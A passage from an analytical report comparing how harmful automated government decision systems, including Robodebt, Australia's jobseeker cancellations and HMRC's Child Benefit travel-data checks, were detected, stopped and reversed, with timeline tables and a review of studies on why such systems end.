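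One of the five, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that the government illegally cancelled the benefits of roughly 310,000 people. The Ombudsman mentions a similar figure when discussing the reconnection rule. If the missing two days are the main reason for counting the cancellations as illegal, many of the 310,000 might have lost their benefits anyway, but nobody can tell who would have reconnected in time. In October 2026 the department began inviting people to claim compensation for wrong cancellations, starting with those who seemed most likely to be eligible based on its records.

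One technical reason to restart the reconnection rule first is that software can count four weeks correctly, whereas deciding whether a penalty is appropriate takes judgement. But the reconnection rule produced about 180 times as many cancellations a year as the rule for persistent failures, so a new error could hurt far more people before anyone noticed. Restarting it also meant changing software in which an earlier repair had already caused a new error. The department should at least have had the Digital Protections Framework in place first.

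Some critics think better software would not solve the problem. Arena's *Social Coercion After Robodebt* (2026) argues that the government's contracts reward employment companies for monitoring jobseekers, and that the reforms announced in May 2026 keep both the companies and the compulsory tasks. This would help explain why the government repaired the penalties instead of abolishing them, though it may also believe the penalties work.

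### Letters about unpaid superannuation

In November 2026 the Robodebt comparison came up again, this time over tax office letters to employers. Australian employers must pay into their workers' superannuation, or pension savings, and owe a charge if they don't. The letters were "nudges" telling employers they might owe this charge.

After reports likened the letters to Robodebt, the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, said on 17 November that the tax office had paused them "as they improve those processes" (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*). The tax office responded to the criticism by saying that it had collected A$2.2 billion in these charges, and that more than A$7 billion of the A$120 billion that employers owe in superannuation each year was going unpaid.

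These figures show that the underlying problem is real, but they don't show how many of the letters were wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency also collected large sums while most of its fraud findings were false.

Like people targeted by Robodebt, an employer who has paid correctly may have to prove it after a mistaken superannuation letter. The comparison is otherwise weaker, because the letter is a nudge that does not yet create a debt, and businesses normally have payroll records, while Robodebt pursued people on low incomes for payslips that were years old. Stopping Robodebt's averaging also cost nobody money they were entitled to, whereas a long pause in the superannuation letters could leave some workers waiting longer for contributions their employers owe.

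## The UK's Child Benefit checks, 2024 to 2026

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended the Child Benefit of 23,794 people because travel records suggested they had left the country. About 60% of them were entitled to the money. HMRC stopped opening new cases roughly two weeks after it noticed the problem, far sooner than the Australian departments had reacted to theirs. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, is the main account and reconstructs the scheme week by week.

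Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK and must tell HMRC if they move abroad. But HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim for a newborn and the child's 16th birthday, so it can keep paying an emigrant for years. HMRC's 2023 *Data Usage Agreement* with the Home Office (the interior ministry) put the loss at £10 million to £30 million a year.

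### How a holiday could look like emigration

HMRC gave the Home Office a list of claimants. The Home Office checked it against the passenger details that airlines send it before flights, and returned the names of those who seemed to have left the UK and stayed away for at least 12 weeks.

Details sent before a flight show who intended to travel, so a person who cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. One woman missed a flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, and then lost her benefit, according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*.

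A missing return record had the same effect. The comparison covered only flights, so anyone who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed to still be abroad. So did people in Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin, since there are no passport checks at the land border. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who had done this after a short break in Italy. Some return flights were missing for no obvious reason. Simon Pilbrow flew from Heathrow to Vienna and back, but HMRC had no record of his return.

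The Home Office had warned HMRC not to rely on the data alone, so HMRC added its own check to the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. The Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with its records and found 4,262 matches. Experienced staff then searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct tax from wages, for signs that these people still worked in the UK. This check removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches. Other checks removed another 79, such as people who had died or no longer received the benefit.

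HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit investigations.

If people cleared by the employment check are included, the travel records were wrong about 1,938 of the 4,183 people HMRC looked into, or 46%. The Home Office had wrongly matched only about 1% of the entitled claimants in the sample, but that was almost as many people as it had matched correctly. In its data protection assessment, HMRC nevertheless called the risk of wrongly flagging families "remote" and "tolerable", and officials expected appeals to correct any mistakes.

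The pilot also failed to reveal the problem in Northern Ireland. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that it had probably covered only about 140 cases there, which may have been too few (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). That explanation is weak. In the later rollout, 744 of 826 Northern Ireland claimants (90%) were eligible, according to a letter to parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026). If the pilot's error rate there was similar, 140 cases were plenty to reveal the problem, provided somebody looked at them separately. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds, said it would have pointed out the risk if HMRC had consulted it.

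### Three changes between the pilot and the rollout

In May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff held a workshop to plan the full rollout. They decided to move the employment check from the start of the process to the end, after HMRC had suspended the payment. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time. HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, because reading a PAYE record takes some judgement. For example, a company pension or a job with an international employer does not show that someone lives in the UK.

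The workshop also introduced a longer letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move there can keep their Child Benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The form had 73 questions over 14 pages, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC sent it to everyone with a European destination, whatever their nationality, without testing it or consulting its own customer service specialists. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many people received the form but believes that most did. Since people who didn't answer lost the benefit, an eligible family could look ineligible because the form was hard to finish.

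The remaining change, which was unplanned, was that the Home Office searched the previous five years for absences, whereas in the pilot it had searched only the previous 12 months. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before. It could have noticed from the departure dates. Every match included one, according to HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), its agreement with the Home Office for the rollout, and HMRC quoted such dates in its letters. Pilbrow's trip to Vienna, for instance, had been in 2023. The longer period also meant that HMRC could suspend benefit for a child who had not yet been born when the parent travelled.

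A cross-government board, chaired jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, had to review the data sharing. HMRC presented the pilot's results to the board in April 2025 and proposed the rollout in June, and final approval came in July. HMRC had already held the workshop by then but did not tell the board what it had decided there. HMRC considered the employment check an internal matter outside the board's remit because staff carried it out after the Home Office had returned the data.

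HMRC probably broke no rule by not reporting its changes to the process. It had to report variations during the pilot, but neither the approval nor its agreement with the Home Office required it to report later changes. The agreement also allowed technical changes without a formal review, and its published text says only that the Home Office looks for people who have not returned "within a specific period". Even so, the board was relying on results from a process that HMRC was about to change. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes, and it now asks public bodies every year whether they have made any.

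Nobody inside HMRC had to approve the changes either. An internal audit in December 2025 found that no single senior official was in charge of the scheme and that staff had made key decisions without a formal risk assessment.

### What the officials decided

HMRC says staff, not software, decided to open each enquiry, suspend each payment and end each claim. Marks also told parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC took "no automated decisions" to end entitlement, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025).

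After the suspension, officials could give people more time, and they weighed the evidence claimants sent. In Michigan, by contrast, the computer could make a finding of fraud on its own when someone did not answer a questionnaire. But British claimants who did not reply also lost their benefit.

The travel data largely determined the suspensions. Officials had a travel match and a few checks for cases such as deaths or government employees posted abroad, and HMRC's procedure was to suspend payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. HMRC had stopped checking wage records before suspending payments. Those records could have contradicted the match, and checking them was the part of the process that most depended on human judgement. Without that check, almost any official would have done what the match suggested.

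The missing employment check explains only some of the wrong suspensions, although it has received much of the blame. The auditors' figures for April 2026 allow an estimate of how many it explains.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
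| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

If the PAYE check had come first and cleared the same 13% as in the pilot, about 3,000 people would have kept their payments. If it had cleared 22%, the figure would have been 5,327. In either case, more than 8,800 eligible people would still have temporarily lost their benefit, many perhaps because they were self-employed or had no job and so had no useful PAYE record.

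Those suspensions happened because HMRC stopped payments before questioning claimants, as it had in the pilot. HMRC thought the pilot's 61% rate of ineligible claims justified this, although that rate meant four in ten of the people it suspended were entitled to their money. A month's benefit for two children is about £195, so asking first and paying all of the roughly 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost less than £2 million, compared with estimated savings of £60 million.

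### Would a weekly alarm have worked?

HMRC wrote in its data protection assessment that weekly meetings would "quickly identify any problematic areas" and allow officials to stop the scheme. Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) confirmed in *Child Benefit* that compliance teams had ways of sharing weekly information, but HMRC does not publish that information. The auditors did publish the number of enquiries and the number of calls that HMRC answered each week. The last column below leaves out enquiries from the same week because many of the people involved would not yet have received their letters.

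| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls | Calls as a share of active enquiries | Calls as a share of enquiries from earlier weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10% | 15% |
| 18 August | 300 | 1,107 | 102 | 9% | 13% |
| 25 August | 240 | 1,325 | 87 | 7% | 8% |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 5% | 6% |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8% | 9% |
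| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4% | 8% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8% | 15% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13% | 22% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 12% | 18% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13% | 18% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13% | 17% |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16% | 17% |

Calls rose from 4% of active enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. The 4% is misleadingly low, because almost half the active enquiries were new that week. But the rise is still clear in the last column, from 8% to 22%.

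Suppose HMRC had set an alarm in advance and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the first week that triggered it. The number of enquiries it could have avoided depends heavily on the alarm's threshold. The last column shows this number, which is how many of the 24,170 enquiries HMRC opened after that week. The total includes about 370 late cases in which HMRC did not suspend payments at the outset.

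| Alarm rule | Week of the first alarm | Enquiries still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reach 5% of active enquiries | 11 August | 23,208 |
| Calls reach 10% of active enquiries | 29 September | 14,606 |
| Calls reach 15% of active enquiries | 27 October | 0 |
| Calls reach 14% of enquiries from earlier weeks, with at least 200 calls | 22 September | 18,213 |

A 10% alarm would have prevented about 60% of the enquiries. If the later cases resembled the rest, about 8,600 eligible people would have kept their payments. A 15% alarm would not have helped.

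The rate in the week of 11 August was 9.8%, and three more calls would have set off the alarm under the 10% rule. An alarm that week would probably have been justified, because HMRC had dropped the employment check before the rollout began, so the faults were already there. The 85 calls are also unlikely to be a chance result, since a normal rate of, say, 6% would have produced about 52. Repeat calls from the same few people make this less certain. A minimum number of calls, as in the last rule, would filter out that week because HMRC had so few cases.

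The better threshold therefore depends on what the alarm triggers. A low threshold could interrupt useful work if the alarm stops the whole scheme because of one busy week of phone calls, but it adds very little work if someone only has to check 100 files. The employment check later cleared 22% of the suspended claimants, so a sample of 100 in mid-August, when HMRC had opened fewer than 1,000 enquiries, would probably have found about 20 people with evidence of a job in the UK.

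All these rules benefit from hindsight. HMRC expected more calls as the scheme grew, and a rate of 13% is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal. The pilot could have established a normal rate if HMRC had set targets for claimants' experience as well as for fraud. Instead, HMRC was partly reassured because complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. With almost seven million families in the system, a few thousand angry people could easily go unnoticed in that total.

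### Stopping the checks and restoring payments

HMRC became aware of the problem in mid-October 2025, when calls were increasing and the first press reports appeared. According to Tomlinson, it told Treasury ministers in late October. The Detail, which investigated the suspensions with the Guardian, says HMRC changed nothing until the two outlets published their reports. It also says HMRC's press office at first denied any wider problem outside Northern Ireland. The calls and the press coverage came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered more.

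The suspensions continued for a time after the problem was noticed. In the week of 20 October HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. It brought back a simpler employment check on 29 October and opened no enquiries after the end of the month.

By mid-November HMRC had automatically restored 5,327 payments because of the employment check. It also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and let them confirm by phone, without sending documents, that they lived in the UK. It had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, and it backdated the payments. A family with two children whose payments stopped for eight weeks would have been about £360 short in the meantime. HMRC could not tell the auditors the average wait.

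By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. Fewer than one in 250 eligible people received any. HMRC cites the low total and the low number of complaints when it discusses how claimants fared. The low total is weak evidence that the suspensions did little damage, because people had to ask for compensation and show loss or distress.

### Why the share of wrong suspensions kept changing

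| Position at | Published | Eligible | Ineligible | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | January 2026 | 17,048 (71%) | 1,109 (5%) | 5,600 (24%) |
| End of December 2025, corrected | September 2026 | 12,800 (54%) | 1,000 (4%) | 10,000 (42%) |
| March 2026 | March 2026 | 13,700 (58%) | 9,600 (40%) | 500 (2%) |
| April 2026 | June 2026 | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 (38%) | 628 (3%) |
| 27 July 2026 | September 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | 9,300 (39%) | 100 (less than 1%) |

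In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that it had restored payments to 71% of the people whose Child Benefit it had suspended. That figure was wrong because HMRC had included people whose cases it had assessed but never opened, as Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains. The correct share was 54% at the end of December, and it had risen to 59% by April.

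The share of ineligible people changed much more, from 4% in December to about 40% two months later. Eligible people tend to reply quickly because they want their money back, while someone who has emigrated may never see the letter. HMRC therefore closed most of the eligible cases first and most of the ineligible ones in January and February, after the deadlines had passed. In December, 93% of the closed cases were eligible, which was much higher than the final error rate.

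The ineligible share has since fallen a little as people won appeals. The same probably happened after the pilot. In November 2025 Marks told MPs that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found ineligible claims, but the auditors later put the share at 61%. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, about 14% of the pilot's ineligible findings were overturned on appeal, which would account for most of the difference.

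The National Audit Office also gave a lower figure in its press summary, where it wrote that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants. This figure seems to leave out the 5,327 people whom the employment check cleared, although they had lost their payments too.

The 59% figure is an estimate. It may be too high, because the simplified employment check was less thorough than the pilot's and the telephone procedure made it easier for ineligible people to keep the benefit. It may also be too low, because HMRC treats people who never replied as ineligible, though some may have been living in the UK and given up on the 73-question form.

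### The capped restart and the savings

HMRC began opening enquiries again in March 2026, three months before the auditors published their report. At first it opened no more than 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked all of them. It raised the limit to 100 a week in the second half of April.

It also changed the process:

- The employment check comes first again.
- Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it decides whether to end the benefit.
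- The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel.
- HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and children born after the trip.
- The first form has at most 18 questions, and claimants can send their evidence online.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries. At 100 a week it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so it must have sped up considerably as the trial phase ended. It had closed only about 650, and almost half of those people were ineligible. If eligible people again reply first, the final share of ineligible people will be higher. HMRC was expanding the scheme before it knew how most of the new cases would end. However, a mistake now does less damage because people keep receiving Child Benefit while they answer the first letter.

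HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,300 for each of roughly 9,500 ineligible claims. That is almost three years of benefit for a family with two children, so most of the saving is presumably future payments that HMRC expects it would otherwise have made. The estimate seems plausible, given how long an emigrant's claim can go unnoticed, but it does not subtract the cost of running or repairing the scheme. HMRC had originally expected to save £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five.

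The auditors concluded that HMRC should keep trying new ways to tackle fraud and error and "should not be deterred by this experience", provided it manages the risks better. There is a good case for this, since HMRC used the travel data to find thousands of people who were no longer entitled to the benefit. The obvious alternative is to ask every family to confirm regularly that it still lives in the UK, which would bother millions of people to find the perhaps 1% who don't. The worst features of the rollout were also easy to remove without giving up the data.

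In September 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that savings would probably fall short of the government's published five-year forecast of about £350 million. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering searching a longer period of travel records again, this time with safeguards for children born after the trip.

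## Why some systems were stopped in days and others in years

The table lists the six main cases from the quickest stop to the slowest. An asterisk marks an entry that is open to dispute.

| | England, A levels | UK, Child Benefit | Michigan | Australia, jobseekers | Australia, Robodebt | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 Aug 2020 | Mar 2024 (pilot), Aug 2025 (rollout) | Oct 2013 | 8 Apr 2022 | Apr 2015 | 2009 (all or nothing), Apr 2013 (risk model) |
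| First warning | 16 Mar 2020 | Mid-Oct 2025* | Spring 2015* | Sept 2023* | Nov 2014 | Oct 2012* |
| Acknowledgement | 17 Aug 2020 | By mid-Nov 2025 | Feb 2016 | Nov 2024* | 27 Nov 2019* | 8 Mar 2017 |
| Stop | 17 Aug 2020 | End of Oct 2025 | Aug 2015* | 4 July 2024 | 19 Nov 2019 | 23 Oct 2019* |
| First bulk reversal | 17 Aug 2020 | By mid-Nov 2025 | By Dec 2016 | After June 2025 | July 2020 | By Apr 2021 |
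| Redress | None recorded | £3,200 in total by Apr 2026 | Jan 2024 | By separate claim | June 2021, June 2026 | Combined with reversal, unfinished |
| Start to stop | 4 days | 3 months from rollout | 22 months | 27 months | 4 years 7 months | About 10 years |
| First warning to stop | 5 months | 2 weeks* | About 4 months* | 10 months* | 5 years | 7 years* |
| Stop to first bulk reversal | Same day | About 2 weeks | Up to 16 months | More than 11 months | 8 months | Up to 18 months |
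| Stop to redress | None recorded | Within 6 months | 8 years 5 months | Unclear | 19 months, then 6 years 7 months | Unfinished after 7 years |
| Affected | 281,000 lowered grades | 14,400 people wrongly suspended | 43,928 findings reversed | 964 people | 433,000 people | 43,753 recognised parents |
| Who forced the stop | Pupils, and Scotland's example | Callers and journalists | Federal pressure and a lawsuit* | Outside lawyers | Two claimants who sued | Judges, MPs and journalists |

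Some disputed dates could change an interval by years. The Home Office told HMRC before the 2024 pilot not to rely on travel data alone. If that was the first warning, HMRC took at least 19 months to stop rather than two weeks. The jobseekers' interval would be more than three years instead of ten months if counted from April 2021, when Services Australia asked about the word "must". The Dutch interval could start as early as 2009, when the State Advocate recommended a milder approach, and end as late as July 2020, when the tax authority switched off the risk model. For Robodebt, the tribunal decision of March 2017 would count as the acknowledgement if other claimants had been able to read it.

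Michigan stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015, but according to FOX 17 (2016), the agency did not say until that autumn that employees would start double-checking the computer. Redden and colleagues attribute the stop to federal pressure and a federal lawsuit, and add that the legislature passed a law in 2017 requiring people to do this work.

England may have taken longer than Michigan to stop its system after the first warning. But this comparison makes Michigan's response look better than it was, because nobody in England received a wrong grade until the last four days of that period.

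The date of an official admission does not reliably show when a system stopped. In Michigan, both Australian cases and the Child Benefit case, the agency stopped the system between eight days and six months before the admission. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, lost in court more than two and a half years before the all-or-nothing approach ended.

### Whether anyone could see the pattern

England is the best evidence that systems are stopped sooner when they harm everyone at once. But the Dutch tax authority also decided on a single day to stop the allowances of the Dadim parents, who shared a lawyer, and five years passed before a state secretary accepted that the suspicion against them had been too weak.

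The Child Benefit letters went to scattered households over about three months, but HMRC still stopped quickly. How soon a system is stopped may depend more on the number of people harmed each week than on whether they all hear on the same day. HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in its busiest week. The Australian employment department was unlawfully cancelling about 36 benefits a month, and at that rate would have taken 12 years to reach as many people.

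Even when many people complain publicly, that may not be enough to stop a system quickly. Robodebt was a national scandal by January 2017, with its own protest campaign, Not My Debt, but it continued for another 34 months.

Adding up complaints and appeals would probably have helped in Michigan, where each lost case looked isolated. It would have helped less with Robodebt, because officials had the 2014 error figures and the pilot results before the full scheme began, and those who saw them did not stop it.

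### Who had to prove the case

The burden of proof probably affects how long one wrong decision stands more than how long the whole system runs. In the three slowest benefit cases that involved debts (Michigan, Robodebt and the Netherlands), the person accused had to produce the evidence, which fits the idea that this burden delays the stop. But HMRC also made parents prove that they lived in Britain, and it stopped within months. In the Australian jobseeker case, evidence from individuals could not have exposed the fault, because no payslip or doctor's note would show that the software skipped a legal step.

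An agency can also delay the end of a harmful system by conceding early to the few people who challenge it. This helps the claimant, but it can remove the test case that would have ended the practice for everyone. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials in Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the formula that had cut disabled people's home care. Something similar happened in two of the cases here. Human Services recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt five days after she sued, and Michigan declared its findings against Grant Bauserman void three weeks after he sued.

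### Money, watchdogs and something to fall back on

Robodebt is the clearest case of a budget that had already counted the expected savings, which were A$4.772 billion. HMRC had also forecast large savings, £366 million over five years, but it still stopped. The jobseeker cancellations were worth perhaps A$1.4 million, yet the department took ten months. Whether the savings would remain after a correction may matter more than their size. HMRC could pause for four months, repair the process and then look for the same emigrants. Robodebt could not be repaired in the same way, because most of its savings depended on the unlawful step.

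Misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman clearly helped Robodebt survive, but truthful answers to a watchdog help only if it asks in time and somebody has to act on its findings. The Dutch Ombudsman reached the right conclusion about Dadim in August 2017, yet the all-or-nothing approach lasted another 26 months. In Michigan, the auditor general reported six months after the system was stopped, and the Australian employment department briefed the Ombudsman's office almost five months after pausing the cancellations.

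England could stop its system overnight because teachers had already submitted grades for almost every pupil, and using them instead took hardly any extra work per case. The other governments also had alternatives, but none that was as ready and took so little work. Australian officials could have asked employers for pay records, as they used to, and the Dutch tax authority could have reclaimed only the missing €190.

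Pi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from four cases that ended within the year they began: the A-level grades, Stanford University's algorithm for distributing Covid vaccines, an eating-disorder charity's chatbot and the South Korean chatbot Lee-Luda. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the organisation could easily switch to an alternative. They argue that more of one factor cannot make up for the lack of another.

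Their argument fits the six cases better than any single explanation. In the two cases that were stopped quickly, the harm was visible and decision-makers had relatively little to lose by stopping. Robodebt had been highly visible since 2017, but decision-makers had a lot to lose by ending it. They could have stopped the jobseeker cancellations with little loss, but hardly anyone outside the department knew about the fault. In Michigan and the Netherlands, neither condition held for most of the time.

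### Why reversal was slow even after the stop

Missing records explain part of the Dutch delay. But Australia's employment department had a list of only 964 people and still took 11 months to start contacting them. Michigan also knew exactly which findings to check, and it took two years.

Reversal also takes longer when people have to apply for it. Dutch parents had to apply for compensation, while HMRC restored thousands of payments automatically about two weeks after it stopped opening enquiries. In Michigan, people did not have to apply for the review, but the agency still examined the findings instead of cancelling them all at once. A government therefore has to choose both who starts the process and whether each file needs a decision. Only Robodebt's refunds and the changes to England's grades largely avoided both applications and case-by-case decisions.

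Michigan's six-month deadline for suing excluded most of the people harmed early on, and the final appeal over it took 21 months. Robodebt's second settlement shows that redress can be slow even without such a deadline.

Deadlines do not reliably make the state act either. The Dutch compensation office missed most of the deadlines that judges set. Pi and colleagues describe a worse example in Idaho, where people with disabilities sued in 2012 over a secret formula that set their care budgets. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula and improve appeals. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for still not doing so, and appointed an outside official to supervise the department.

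Finally, harm can spread to other debts and agencies. This slowed the Dutch operation much more than Robodebt's refunds, because the Dutch operation tried to repair all of the harm, while the refunds left such losses to the courts.

In all six cases the authorities went back to the old decisions, which is unusual. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) found that most organisations that abandoned a system after using it did not reconsider its past decisions. It found no sign that employers looked again at CVs that software had rejected, or that child-welfare agencies reopened closed investigations. England's A levels were one of its few exceptions. In Arkansas, three plaintiffs received a total of $460,000, while hundreds of people with similar cuts got nothing.

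Some reversals may have gone unrecorded. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed systems leave behind, points out that reporting tends to stop once a system is gone. Amazon, for instance, never published a review of an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", so outsiders can only guess whether it influenced the company's later practices.

### How much six cases can establish

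With seven explanations and only six cases, at least one explanation was likely to fit most of the cases by chance. If none of the seven were related to speed, and a coin toss decided whether each one applied to each case, there would still be a 20% chance that at least one would perfectly separate the two quick stops from the four slow ones, in either direction. There would be an 82% chance that at least one would get five or more of the six right.

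The idea that systems were stopped quickly when the harm was visible and stopping was easy deserves even more suspicion, because it was formed after looking at the outcomes. England is also one of the four cases behind Pi and colleagues' conclusion, so their agreement with this idea is only partly independent. The cases cannot show how much sooner a given reform would get a system stopped, or whether it would have changed any of these outcomes.

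Some of the explanations are still worth taking seriously because they rest on evidence about how a delay happened. Documents show officials removing the word "averaging" from a brief, and HMRC's records show calls rising week by week. Such evidence is much stronger than a pattern across six rows, but it supports claims about a particular case, and the same cause may be rare elsewhere.

### What larger samples add

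Redden and colleagues counted every reason that contributed to the cancellation of 61 systems, and studied 12 of the systems more closely, with 23 interviews. The most common reason was government doubt about whether the system worked (31 systems), followed by criticism or protest from civil society (26), critical journalism (24) and legal action (19). Only 12 cancellations involved a critical government review.

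These counts support the view that outsiders matter, but they do not show that press coverage makes a stop more likely, because they leave out how often journalists criticised systems that governments kept. The sample also differs from the six cases here. Of its 61 cases, 32 were in policing and law and only 12 in welfare, and 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition.

The dates Redden and colleagues give for their case studies imply a median of about four years from beginning to end. The range is from one year for a Danish child-welfare model to 11 for PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used to predict crime. The median is rough because the dates are whole years and some of the systems never got beyond development or a trial.

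Johnson and colleagues included systems that survived, which makes comparison possible. They built timelines for 40 campaigns against an algorithm, 24 of which had led somebody to abandon it. They identified seven factors that affected the outcome and its speed:

- whether people used the system themselves or an organisation used it on them;
- what its owners wanted from it;
- how many other processes depended on it;
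- whether the public knew about it;
- whether outsiders could test it;
- how visible the criticism was;
- what regulators could do.

Consumer products were stopped sooner than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Publicity could also get a system stopped quickly. Oregon's child-welfare agency had been piloting a risk-scoring tool for four years but decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

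Executive and court action took by far the longest. The lawyers in the Idaho case spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement. But people mostly go to court after an agency has refused to listen, so these long timelines don't show that lawsuits delay the end of a system. With Robodebt, four years passed before anyone sued, and the announcement came nine months after Masterton's lawsuit.

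The study stopped adding cases once new ones no longer suggested new themes, which is a sensible way to find possible causes but not to measure how common they are. It also relied on public material, where an internal legal warning normally appears only after an inquiry or a leak, so its timelines date public criticism more reliably than they date the first warning.

Pi and colleagues took many of their 43 cases from the earlier study, so the two studies are not independent either. They found that 13 disputes ended in the year they began, 14 lasted between one and eight years, and 16 were still going on in 2026. Some of the 13 short disputes failed, including a hunger strike outside an AI company that changed nothing.

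Ten of the cases concern software that a public body used or planned to use to assess people:

| Case | Length of the dispute in years |
|---|---|
| England's A-level grades | Less than 1 |
| New Zealand's priority score for surgery | 1 |
| New Zealand's model for children at risk | 2 |
| Houston's ratings of teachers | 3 |
| Missouri's test for Medicaid care | 5 |
| Arkansas's home care formula | 7 |
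| Jordan's cash assistance ranking | More than 7 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 8 |
| Argentina's teenage pregnancy predictions | More than 8 |
| Idaho's care budgets | More than 14 |

The median dispute lasted about six years, so Robodebt looks fairly ordinary and England looks exceptional. But a dispute can outlast the system because it includes the fight over compensation. The coding is also inconsistent. The table of results gives a length of zero for a case about McDonald's timekeeping software, but the description of that case mentions lawsuits from 2014 that are still under way.

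Officials' first reactions do not seem to predict how long it takes to stop a system. The English government defended its algorithm much as Arkansas had defended its own, and Boris Johnson called the English system "robust" and "dependable". That defence failed within days, while Arkansas's lasted for years.

### Most recorded incidents never end in a stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used a far larger sample from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models from rival companies independently coded 1,400 incidents, and 1,213 remained after Perez removed those in which AI was incidental. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions, 58 came from agencies and governments, 41 from courts, 34 from platforms and other infrastructure providers, and 32 from technical cut-offs inside the system.

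The 80% does not estimate how often harmful government software keeps running, because the catalogue includes many deepfakes, defamation cases and other harmful content, and Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. The two models also classified the type of stop differently in a fifth of the incidents. Robodebt is listed as a court-ordered stop, although Perez notes that the court's order came eight days after the government's announcement. The breakdown shows which institution acted, which may not be the one whose pressure led to the stop.

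Perez judged that in 632 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, stopping it would have required a new power or technology, usually a legal power. In the other 340, a means of stopping the system existed but nobody used it. The six government cases resembled these 340 while they ran. Each agency could have stopped its system at any time, so giving it more authority would not have solved the problem.

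*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) offers some evidence on the burden of proof from 168 legal cases in 19 countries. People who obtained at least some evidence about how the system treated them won 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), while those without it won one of 11 (9%). Cases without such evidence were also more often unresolved (17 of 28, compared with 31 of 140). Even if everyone still waiting without evidence won and everyone still waiting with it lost, the success rate would be higher with evidence (72%) than without it (64%).

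Stewart acknowledges that access to evidence may not have caused the wins. Strong cases attract better lawyers, who are better at obtaining documents. Stewart also coded all the cases alone and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, but claimants who can do that already have a better case.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, give a reason to distrust all lists of publicly reported failures. They searched 2,109 entries in another incident database and found 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which had already been in use. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions to abandon a system, while problems in developing or running it contributed to 26. They then surveyed people who work on AI. The 28 usable replies described 12 abandoned projects, and development problems were the most common reason for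 abandoning them. The survey is tiny, but the contrast makes sense, because neither teams nor journalists have much reason to publicize a program that was dropped for working badly.

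## Rolling back deployed AI

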